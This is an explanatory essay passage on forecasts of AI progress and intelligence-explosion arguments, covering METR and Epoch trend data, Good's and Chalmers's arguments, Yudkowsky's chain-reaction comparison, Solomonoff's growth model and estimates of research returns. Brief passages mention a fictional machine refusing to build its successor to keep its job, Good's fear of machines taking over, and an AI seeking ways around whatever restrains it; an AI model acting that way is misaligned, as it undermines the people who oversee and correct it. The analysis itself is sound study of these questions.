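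In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and then say which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor runs until 2029 and uses a much harder version of the test, with two-hour interviews.

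The hardware came later than Kurzweil forecast, although he had a century of data for it, while convincing conversation, for which he had no curve, may have come earlier than he forecast. He also expected the software to come from brain scans, but engineers got it mainly by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. His date for human-level AI may still be about right, but that would not validate the method that produced it.

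### Trends in AI capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks AI progress by estimating each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025.

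The growth is roughly exponential, but the doubling time depends on where the fit begins. The last column of this table starts from a horizon of 12 hours, about the level that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026, and extends each trend for two years:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | 12 hours becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 4 working weeks |
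| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 14 working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | nearly 2 working years |

Fits to more recent data give shorter doubling times. This is consistent with a curve that bends upward, but also with a single change of pace around 2024, perhaps when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A few years of data cannot separate these explanations, and the more recent fits also include fewer models, so each model affects them more. Later estimates are in between. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months.

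METR can no longer tell whether the trend has continued. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The test set has too few tasks that long for a very capable model to fail. METR described its June time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A plateau on its chart after that point would reflect the limits of the tasks more than the limits of the models.

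The research organization Epoch AI avoids this ceiling by combining many tests into one scale, its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. An analysis with data up to September 2026 finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress sped up once and has since been steady, with no sign yet of the continuous acceleration in Kurzweil's formula.

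A straight line on Epoch's index does not mean that progress is slow or linear, because a point on the index has no fixed size in the world. Epoch places tests and models on the scale according to which models pass which tests, and the same models could produce a straight line or a steep curve if Epoch rescaled it. METR's unit has an everyday meaning, and steady progress on that measure is exponential. The change of pace in 2024 is a firmer result, because the two organizations found it with different methods, though they used many of the same models.

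### One curve and technology as a whole

One can find support for almost any shape of curve by choosing the technology. Bess, a critic of Kurzweil, accepts that exponential trends can last for a while in isolated areas such as chips, the example that believers in acceleration most often choose. Passenger aircraft improved rapidly for fifty years but now fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s. According to Sandberg's review, D. J. LePoire sorted the discoveries of physics into subfields and found that the whole fits an S-curve with its midpoint in 1925. But François Meyer and Jacques Vallée found faster-than-exponential growth, made up of many smaller S-curves, in power, speed and even typesetting.

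Even smooth exponential progress may take growing effort to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, they estimate that the growth from a given amount of research halves about every 13 years.

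This is compatible with the second step of Kurzweil's law, in which people spend more on a technology as it improves. But it changes how to interpret the straight line on the chart. If each chip generation made the next one easier to design, as his first step suggests, the same number of researchers should have produced faster and faster progress. Instead, each researcher contributed less, and the industry made up for it by hiring more of them. Moore's law held for as long as it did partly because companies planned around it and paid whatever the next doubling cost. No company can keep increasing its research staff eighteenfold every forty years forever unless something other than people can do the research.

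## The argument that intelligence can improve itself explosively

As long as people design computers, faster progress needs more people, and the supply of clever engineers grows slowly. If computers designed computers, the research would produce its own researchers. Good expected an explosion in that case, and he gave his reasons in a single paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long. Most of the rest of the paper is about memory, meaning and how groups of neurons might store them.

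### Good's argument step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

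The first step is a definition and the second is hard to dispute, but the third doesn't quite follow. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something better than people could, but the result may still be worse than the machine that designed it. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes this gap by assuming that people designed the first such machine. That machine is then no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design a better machine than people can, it can design one better than itself.

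The fourth step has a larger gap, because Good's paragraph does not rule out an endless series of better machines whose total improvement is small. Chalmers imagines that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, yet all the gains together come to about 21%.

Good did have a view about the size of the first jump. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the factor of two. He also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because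 it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could keep its job and improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

### The parts that people leave out

The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good's paragraph usually omit two things. One is the proviso that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Danaylov, Chalmers and Sandberg all end the quotation just before this proviso. Without it, the argument sounds like a promise that people will never need to invent anything again, but Good made that depend on the machine's cooperation. He hoped the machine would tell us how to control it, and did not claim to know how himself.

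The other omission is the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good believed such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make people redundant. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain".

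Good later became more certain that the outcome would be bad. Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote for a computing award in 1998, when he was 82. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines taking over, and he compared us to lemmings. He did not withdraw any of the four steps in his argument. He had given up hope that the machine would be docile, as his proviso required, but the other steps don't depend on it.

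### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wrote out the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He defines three grades of machine. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

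1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. These qualifications make his claim much more careful than Good's "unquestionably". The exception for defeaters doesn't make the argument true by definition, because not every obstacle counts as one. If AI+ systems tried to design better systems and could not, the third premise would be false.

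Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

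The second premise holds if people build the first AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation only copies the same mind more faithfully. Many fast copies might, however, help people find another method. Programming, artificial evolution and machine learning probably are extendible. The systems whose time horizons METR measures come from machine learning, and developers have repeatedly made them more capable by extending that method. This is better evidence for the premise than Chalmers had in 2010, but it does not guarantee that the method will keep working above the human level.

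The third premise restates Good's reasoning and makes its missing assumption explicit. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. Forty-nine such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that the gains would remain proportionate, and Chalmers considers the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. He notes that it needs to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

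The thesis also assumes that intelligence can be measured numerically, but for any scale on which the argument works there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Some researchers also doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without referring to intelligence, using two abilities, G and H. Systems with more of G are proportionately better at creating systems with G, and H is something we care about that increases with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, programming skill could explode, and reasoning would explode with it.

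This version claims less than it seems to, because an explosion in programming skill leads to an explosion only in abilities that correlate with it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Good defines his machine as surpassing people at every intellectual activity, so the question of whether abilities correlate does not arise in his version.

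### The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

A series of improvements dies out or explodes depending on how many further improvements each one leads to. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains this using the first human-made nuclear chain reaction.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the pile. The reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. While *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose after every pull and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, the level doubled every two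 minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reaction down.

Now suppose that each improvement to an AI leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. Starting from one improvement, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

If k is below 1, the total approaches $1/(1-k)$, which is ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit:

| k | Total after 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
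|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

A small difference in k thus has an enormous effect in the long run, but after ten generations the totals for k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 still differ by a factor of less than three.

The condition that the improvements are the same size matters. If each one leads to 1.5 others that are only 60% as large, the effective k is 0.9 and the process dies out, even though the number of improvements keeps growing. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require k to stay above 1 forever. If k were 1.1 for fifty generations and then fell to 0.9 because the easy improvements had run out, the total would level off at about 2,100, over 200 times what a constant k of 0.9 would give. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level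 AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, which a temporary k above 1 could achieve.

Although k determines whether there is an explosion, the explosion's speed also depends on how long each generation takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were delayed because they came from other atoms that broke down later. The immediate, or *prompt*, neutrons had a k below 1 (0.9946), so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed ones appeared. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

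Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. A system could rewrite its own software or get access to more servers quickly, while new chip factories would take years. He describes three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Progress gets harder so fast that returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. If a million units of work buy 14 units of improvement, reinvesting those 14 buys almost nothing more. A million copies of von Neumann would then achieve little more than one, and life would go on much as before.
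- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. AI makes this growth faster as it takes over more of the work, but no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who has predicted that the economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **Explosion (prompt k well above 1).** One system improves itself with resources it can get at once, and by the time these run out it is clever enough to build much better hardware.

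Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy. The behaviour of uranium is no evidence about the value of k for an AI. There is also an important difference: unlike uranium bricks, which don't push the control rod back out, an AI pursuing a goal may look for ways around whatever is holding it back.

The pile also shows how a trend line can mislead. Fermi could predict which pull of the rod would start the reaction because he understood neutrons and uranium. Someone who knew only the graph of neutron levels would have seen them rise and level off several times and might have expected the same again. If Yudkowsky is right that intelligence has a similar threshold, Kurzweil could not have found it from the smooth historical curves he relies on. Nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to calculate their k as Fermi did for the pile.

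### Faster thought and better thought

Another version of the feedback loop needs no improvement in the quality of thought. Chalmers quotes it from *Staring into the Singularity*, an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the researchers, and that the researchers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

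$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The limit comes sooner if the researchers can use each small gain in speed immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling. Their speed then grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite after $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9, years. Yudkowsky's article predicted the Singularity by 2021. He has since marked it obsolete and no longer endorses either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

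Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which thought gets better. Either could happen without the other, which is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine that each generation of machines needs two years of its designers' own time:

| What improves in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed doubles, intelligence stays the same | Unlimited speed within four years, but no thought that a human could not have had |
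| Intelligence rises by 10%, speed stays the same | A hundredfold increase in intelligence after 98 years |
| Both | Unlimited speed and intelligence within four years |

Chalmers proposed the last case, which he said would truly deserve the name "singularity". The slow middle case also meets his definition of an intelligence explosion, though someone who lived through part of it might not call it one.

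In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter compared how such an explosion would look from inside and outside. If a whole society lived in a computer and everything in it sped up equally, its members would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. In Yudkowsky's example, each doubling would still take two years of their own time. They would experience ordinary exponential growth, while people outside would see it happen within four years.

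Waiting for physical work would soon become a serious problem for the researchers. After ten doublings, they would think about a thousand times as fast as a human. If making and testing a new chip still took three months, they would wait about 250 years of their own time for the result. A speed explosion therefore requires either that physical work speed up along with thought or that the researchers can do almost everything by calculation. Better thought, as opposed to faster thought, might help, since a cleverer designer could get more from each experiment.

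### Solomonoff's model

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which artificial intelligence became a field. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) worked out what would happen if machines joined the people who make computers cheaper. He listed future milestones, including a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and a machine near the human level in fields such as mathematics and science. He thought the general theory was the main bottleneck and might take from one to fifty years.

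His equations apply after all of this has happened. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let $R$ be the rate of spending on AI. If $R$ is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. The community grows as money buys machines:

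$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx$$

The larger the community, the faster it makes computing cheaper:

$$\frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Solomonoff assumed that people working alone would double $x$ every four years, which makes $A = (\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would do it in two years.

To combine the equations, write the second as $dx/dt = Acx$ and multiply both sides by $R$. Since $Rx$ is $dc/dt$, this gives $R\,dx/dt = Ac\,dc/dt$. Adding up both sides from the start gives $R(x-1) = A(c^2-1)/2$, so

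$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right)$$

The square is the important part. As the community grows, computing power per dollar rises roughly with the square of its size, and so does the number of new machines that the same budget buys each year. For any positive $R$, the community becomes infinite after

$$T = \int_1^\infty \frac{dc}{R + \frac{A}{2}(c^2-1)}$$

Solomonoff gave this time for three levels of spending, and Sandberg repeats his figures. Working out the integral directly gives slightly shorter times:

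| $R$ | Solomonoff's figure | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The discrepancy is a little over a month in each case. It may be a rounding error from solving the equation in small steps, and it doesn't affect the argument. The weak influence of money is more interesting. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because the price of computing keeps falling.

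The middle row is the one that Solomonoff used for his forecast. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years would bring this down to about 100 million dollars in 2025. Somebody who then spent ten million dollars a year would reach infinity around 2036. His equations give this path:

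| Years after the start | Size of the community | Computing power per dollar | Time to double it | Size of the community without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years | 1.9 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months | 3.6 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks | 4.2 |

The last column shows what the same spending would buy if computing power kept doubling every four years no matter how many machines joined the research. The feedback hardly matters for the first five years. Most of its effect comes in the final year or so, so anyone who waited for clear evidence of an acceleration would have little time to react.

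In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff wrote that his estimate for the cost of a brain might be three to ten times too low, but that a second mistake might cancel this out. Human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of speech, he argued, but the parts of one large machine would have full access to one another, so a machine with ten times the capacity should do much more than ten times the science. This argument accounts for quality of thought in a model that otherwise only counts researchers. His four-year doubling time was also cautious. Kurzweil's later figures imply an average of about a year and a half, which would cut the eleven-year wait to less than six years.

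The weaker assumption is that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Near the end of the table, a hundred times as many researchers have to double the power of computers every two weeks, including the time needed to build and install the new machines. Solomonoff identified the continued fall in the cost of computing as the critical part of his model. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits, and for those not yet in sight he had "only a faith based on performance of the past".

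### Why infinity stands for a change of regime

Solomonoff's model and the speed explosion both follow Sandberg's formula $X' = gX^\varphi$ with an exponent of 2, at least once the machines are doing most of the research. The solution for any exponent above 1, starting from $X = 1$, is

$$X = \bigl(1 - (\varphi - 1)gt\bigr)^{-1/(\varphi-1)}$$

The bracket reaches zero, and $X$ becomes infinite, at $t = 1/((\varphi-1)g)$. Each doubling of $X$ takes $2^{1-\varphi}$ times as long as the one before, which is half as long for an exponent of 2 and 93% as long for an exponent of 1.1. Because the doublings shorten by a constant proportion, infinitely many of them take a finite time.

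Feedback can produce a singularity even if no single contribution is strong enough to do so alone. Sandberg describes an economic model in which existing technology and capital both contribute to new technology, each with its own exponent. Even with a fixed population and a constant savings rate, the model has a finite-time singularity if the two exponents add up to more than 1, as they would if each were 0.6.

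The roboticist Hans Moravec first assumed that computer performance rises exponentially with the world's knowledge. If people working unaided add to knowledge at a constant rate, performance grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their performance, performance reaches a singularity, becoming infinite at a definite date. If people and computers work together, that date comes exactly one doubling time after computers first contribute as much as people, where the doubling time is the one for people working unaided. Moravec thought the assumed exponential link was far too optimistic and tried several weaker links between knowledge and performance, but these also produced singularities.

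None of these modellers needed to believe that anything would become infinite. In Yudkowsky's example, the thirtieth doubling of computing speed would take about an eighth of a second, less time than light needs to circle the Earth, so the equation must have stopped being true by then. Solomonoff, like Sandberg after him, took the infinity to mark where the equations break down. He thought "infinity is a bit high", and instead considered a research community a hundred times as large as today's. He compared the effect to receiving a century of discoveries in one year, from relativity and the car to lasers and the digital computer.

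Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, reach a similar conclusion from physics. They regard a singularity in a growth curve as a sign of an abrupt "change of regime", like water starting to boil. The forces that drive growth in the model become so strong that something the model leaves out has to take over. Chalmers expects the limits of physics to play this role in an intelligence explosion, and he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. If he is right, the change of regime could come after machines had become far more intelligent than humans.

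The curve alone cannot show what the new regime will be. Rein Taagepera's model of population, technology and natural resources at first heads for infinity in the same way, but what happens next depends on which limit it reaches first. If resources run out, the population stops growing and probably declines. If recycling becomes good enough in time, the original pattern continues until it reaches another limit. If the population becomes very large while resources remain, growth changes to a double exponential.

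## Whether the feedback is strong enough for an explosion

In Solomonoff's model, the research community becomes infinite because he assumed that twice as many researchers would improve computers twice as fast, no matter how much progress they had already made. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a growing community may only keep progress steady, or progress may slow. Researchers now try to determine which of these would happen by estimating the returns to research, usually written *r*.

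### How r separates acceleration from fading

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. "Software" covers everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or copies that are better to an equivalent degree.

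Suppose AI systems do all the research and nobody adds any chips. Eth and Davidson start with a single AI that writes one research paper a month, and assume that the first two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. The table continues their two examples, with that number either tripling or rising by half each time.

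| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Research gets harder in both cases. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, twice as many AIs have three times as much work, so each doubling takes 50% longer (r is about 0.63). If each doubling needs only 50% more papers, it takes 25% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months (r is about 1.7). If each doubling needed twice as many papers, r would be 1 and growth would be exponential.

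The same result follows from two equations. Let $S$ be the level of software and $E$ the total research done so far, both starting at 1. By the definition of r, software is $E^r$. Research is done by AIs whose number is proportional to $S$, so

$$S = E^r, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = S, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = r\,S^{\,2 - 1/r}$$

This is Sandberg's growth formula with an exponent of $2 - 1/r$, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Solomonoff's exponent of 2 is the case in which r is infinite and research never gets harder.

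Progress can be very fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI takes over the research when software takes a month to double. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months, which they think is roughly comparable to a year of present progress from software and hardware together. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and there would be infinitely many doublings in less than three months if r never fell.

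### Published estimates of r

r also applies to human research, so analysts can estimate it from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson do this very roughly for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That makes r about 4, a figure they advise treating with particular caution.

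Epoch AI made more careful estimates for single fields. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) then estimated r for AI software as a whole, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same figure.

| Field | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
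| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Epoch AI |
| Learning by trial and error, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Solving logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| AI software, with computing power growing as before | 1 to 4 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software, with computing power fixed | 0.5 to 2 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Davidson and Houlden |

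Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but the ranges for AI as a whole extend well below 1 once computing power is fixed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, trial-and-error learning and language models, and again got a range that extends above and below 1. They also doubt the data. For instance, Epoch's study of image recognition measured research by the number of researchers in the field, which leaves out how good they were. The study also measured the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AIs in the model depends on the computing power needed to run them.

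Eth and Davidson raised their estimate of r because improvements of different kinds multiply one another, and because AI systems learn to do new things as well as doing old things more efficiently. They think each of these might double r. Both points are reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is a guess, and without the adjustments several of the estimates would be too close to 1 to support any prediction.

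Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

### Good ideas become harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that believers have not justified their growth assumptions. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve faster and faster until they surpass us by as much as we surpass mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

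Chalmers offered little evidence for his proportionality thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this example comes from one moment at the very start of a field, when discoveries are easiest. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers. Both criticisms seem right. Estimates of r are better evidence because they cover decades of research and do not depend on a measure of intelligence.

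Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites the study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in which the chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going. He argues that replacing people with machines would not help, because the machines would face the same remaining problems.

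Research on chips increased eighteenfold over 43 years, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r was about 5. Davidson got a similar figure for the graphics chips that AI runs on. Thorstad's clearest example of ideas becoming harder to find therefore comes from a field in which r was far above the threshold. Transistors could not do the research, so progress in chips did not explode.

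Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. A constant r already allows for this, because each doubling needs more research than the last by a constant factor. His objection succeeds if r falls below 1 before machines have improved much. Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall eventually, but nobody has data on how soon.

### The slowest step

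If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, and thinks a single step that cannot speed up would be enough to stop an explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bottleneck can limit apparent acceleration to a brief "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing needed for that process to zero, the total falls only by half. Progress would look impressive until that point, but would then depend entirely on improving the other process.

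Eth and Davidson answer that systems able to do all AI research could work on whatever was slowest. They discuss training a new model, which can take several months. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, developers could train in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to make a bigger model. As long as each training run was shorter than the last, the delays would shrink towards zero. Training time would then slow an explosion without necessarily preventing it, though any efficiency used to shorten training can't also make the model more capable.

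The supply of training data may be harder to speed up. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI can invent mathematical problems, keep the answers that pass a check and train on them. The same method works for much of programming. It works less well where only experience can show whether an answer was good, as with a business plan.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a *narrow* acceleration possible, in which AI rapidly improves at programming, mathematics and algorithm design while its usefulness elsewhere grows at an ordinary pace. That would satisfy the mathematical condition for acceleration without producing Good's machine, which has to surpass people at everything. They also note that a narrow system might discover how to learn from very little experience, and the acceleration could then spread.

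### Physical limits and the measurement of intelligence

Thorstad's objection from physics is that every growing technology eventually meets a limit. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers force too much power through them, and factories cost billions of dollars. These are limits on chips, but a software explosion would use the chips that already exist, so it would instead be limited by how much anyone can do with a given amount of computing.

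Nobody knows where that limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason for it to be just above the human level. They expect the first systems capable of automating AI research to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests there is plenty of waste to remove. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about ten trillion times as efficient before it reached its limit. This figure is highly speculative, but the argument would hold with a small fraction of that gain.

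Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than its inputs. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear improvement.

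The improvement looks linear partly because of the scales people use. In chess, a player with a lead of 400 Elo points should score about ten times as many game points as their opponent, and a player with a lead of 800 should score about a hundred times as many. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in this ratio, and we can't tell from chess results alone which measure is right for intelligence.

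An explosion depends on how much a better AI speeds up research. Eth and Davidson define a doubling of software by the amount of thinking it delivers, and Cunningham and colleagues measure the whole loop, from better algorithms to better AI to more research, so that the scale used for intelligence cancels out. Both approaches deal with the problem of units, but Thorstad still has a good point, because a system a thousand times as productive at AI research may not have the godlike powers that some writers expect of a mind a thousand times as intelligent.

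### Can thinking replace experiments?

The dispute over r is increasingly about computing power. AI researchers use most of their computing power for experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs used only about 10% of the computing power that went to research and development.

A laboratory might have 100 researchers and enough chips to run 100 experiments at once. AI could then give it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers but no more chips. If every discovery needs an experiment of a fixed size, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips. If more careful thought can replace some experiments, the laboratory may speed up enormously. Economists would call researchers and computing power *complements* in the first case and *substitutes* in the second.

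Past progress does not show which of these is closer to the truth, because both inputs grew together. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two inputs by examining how the laboratories responded to changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do.

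Eth and Davidson think researchers could get around a shortage of chips in several ways. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A huge supply of AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear. Eth and Davidson still lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when computing power is fixed, so they do not expect these methods to make up for the whole loss.

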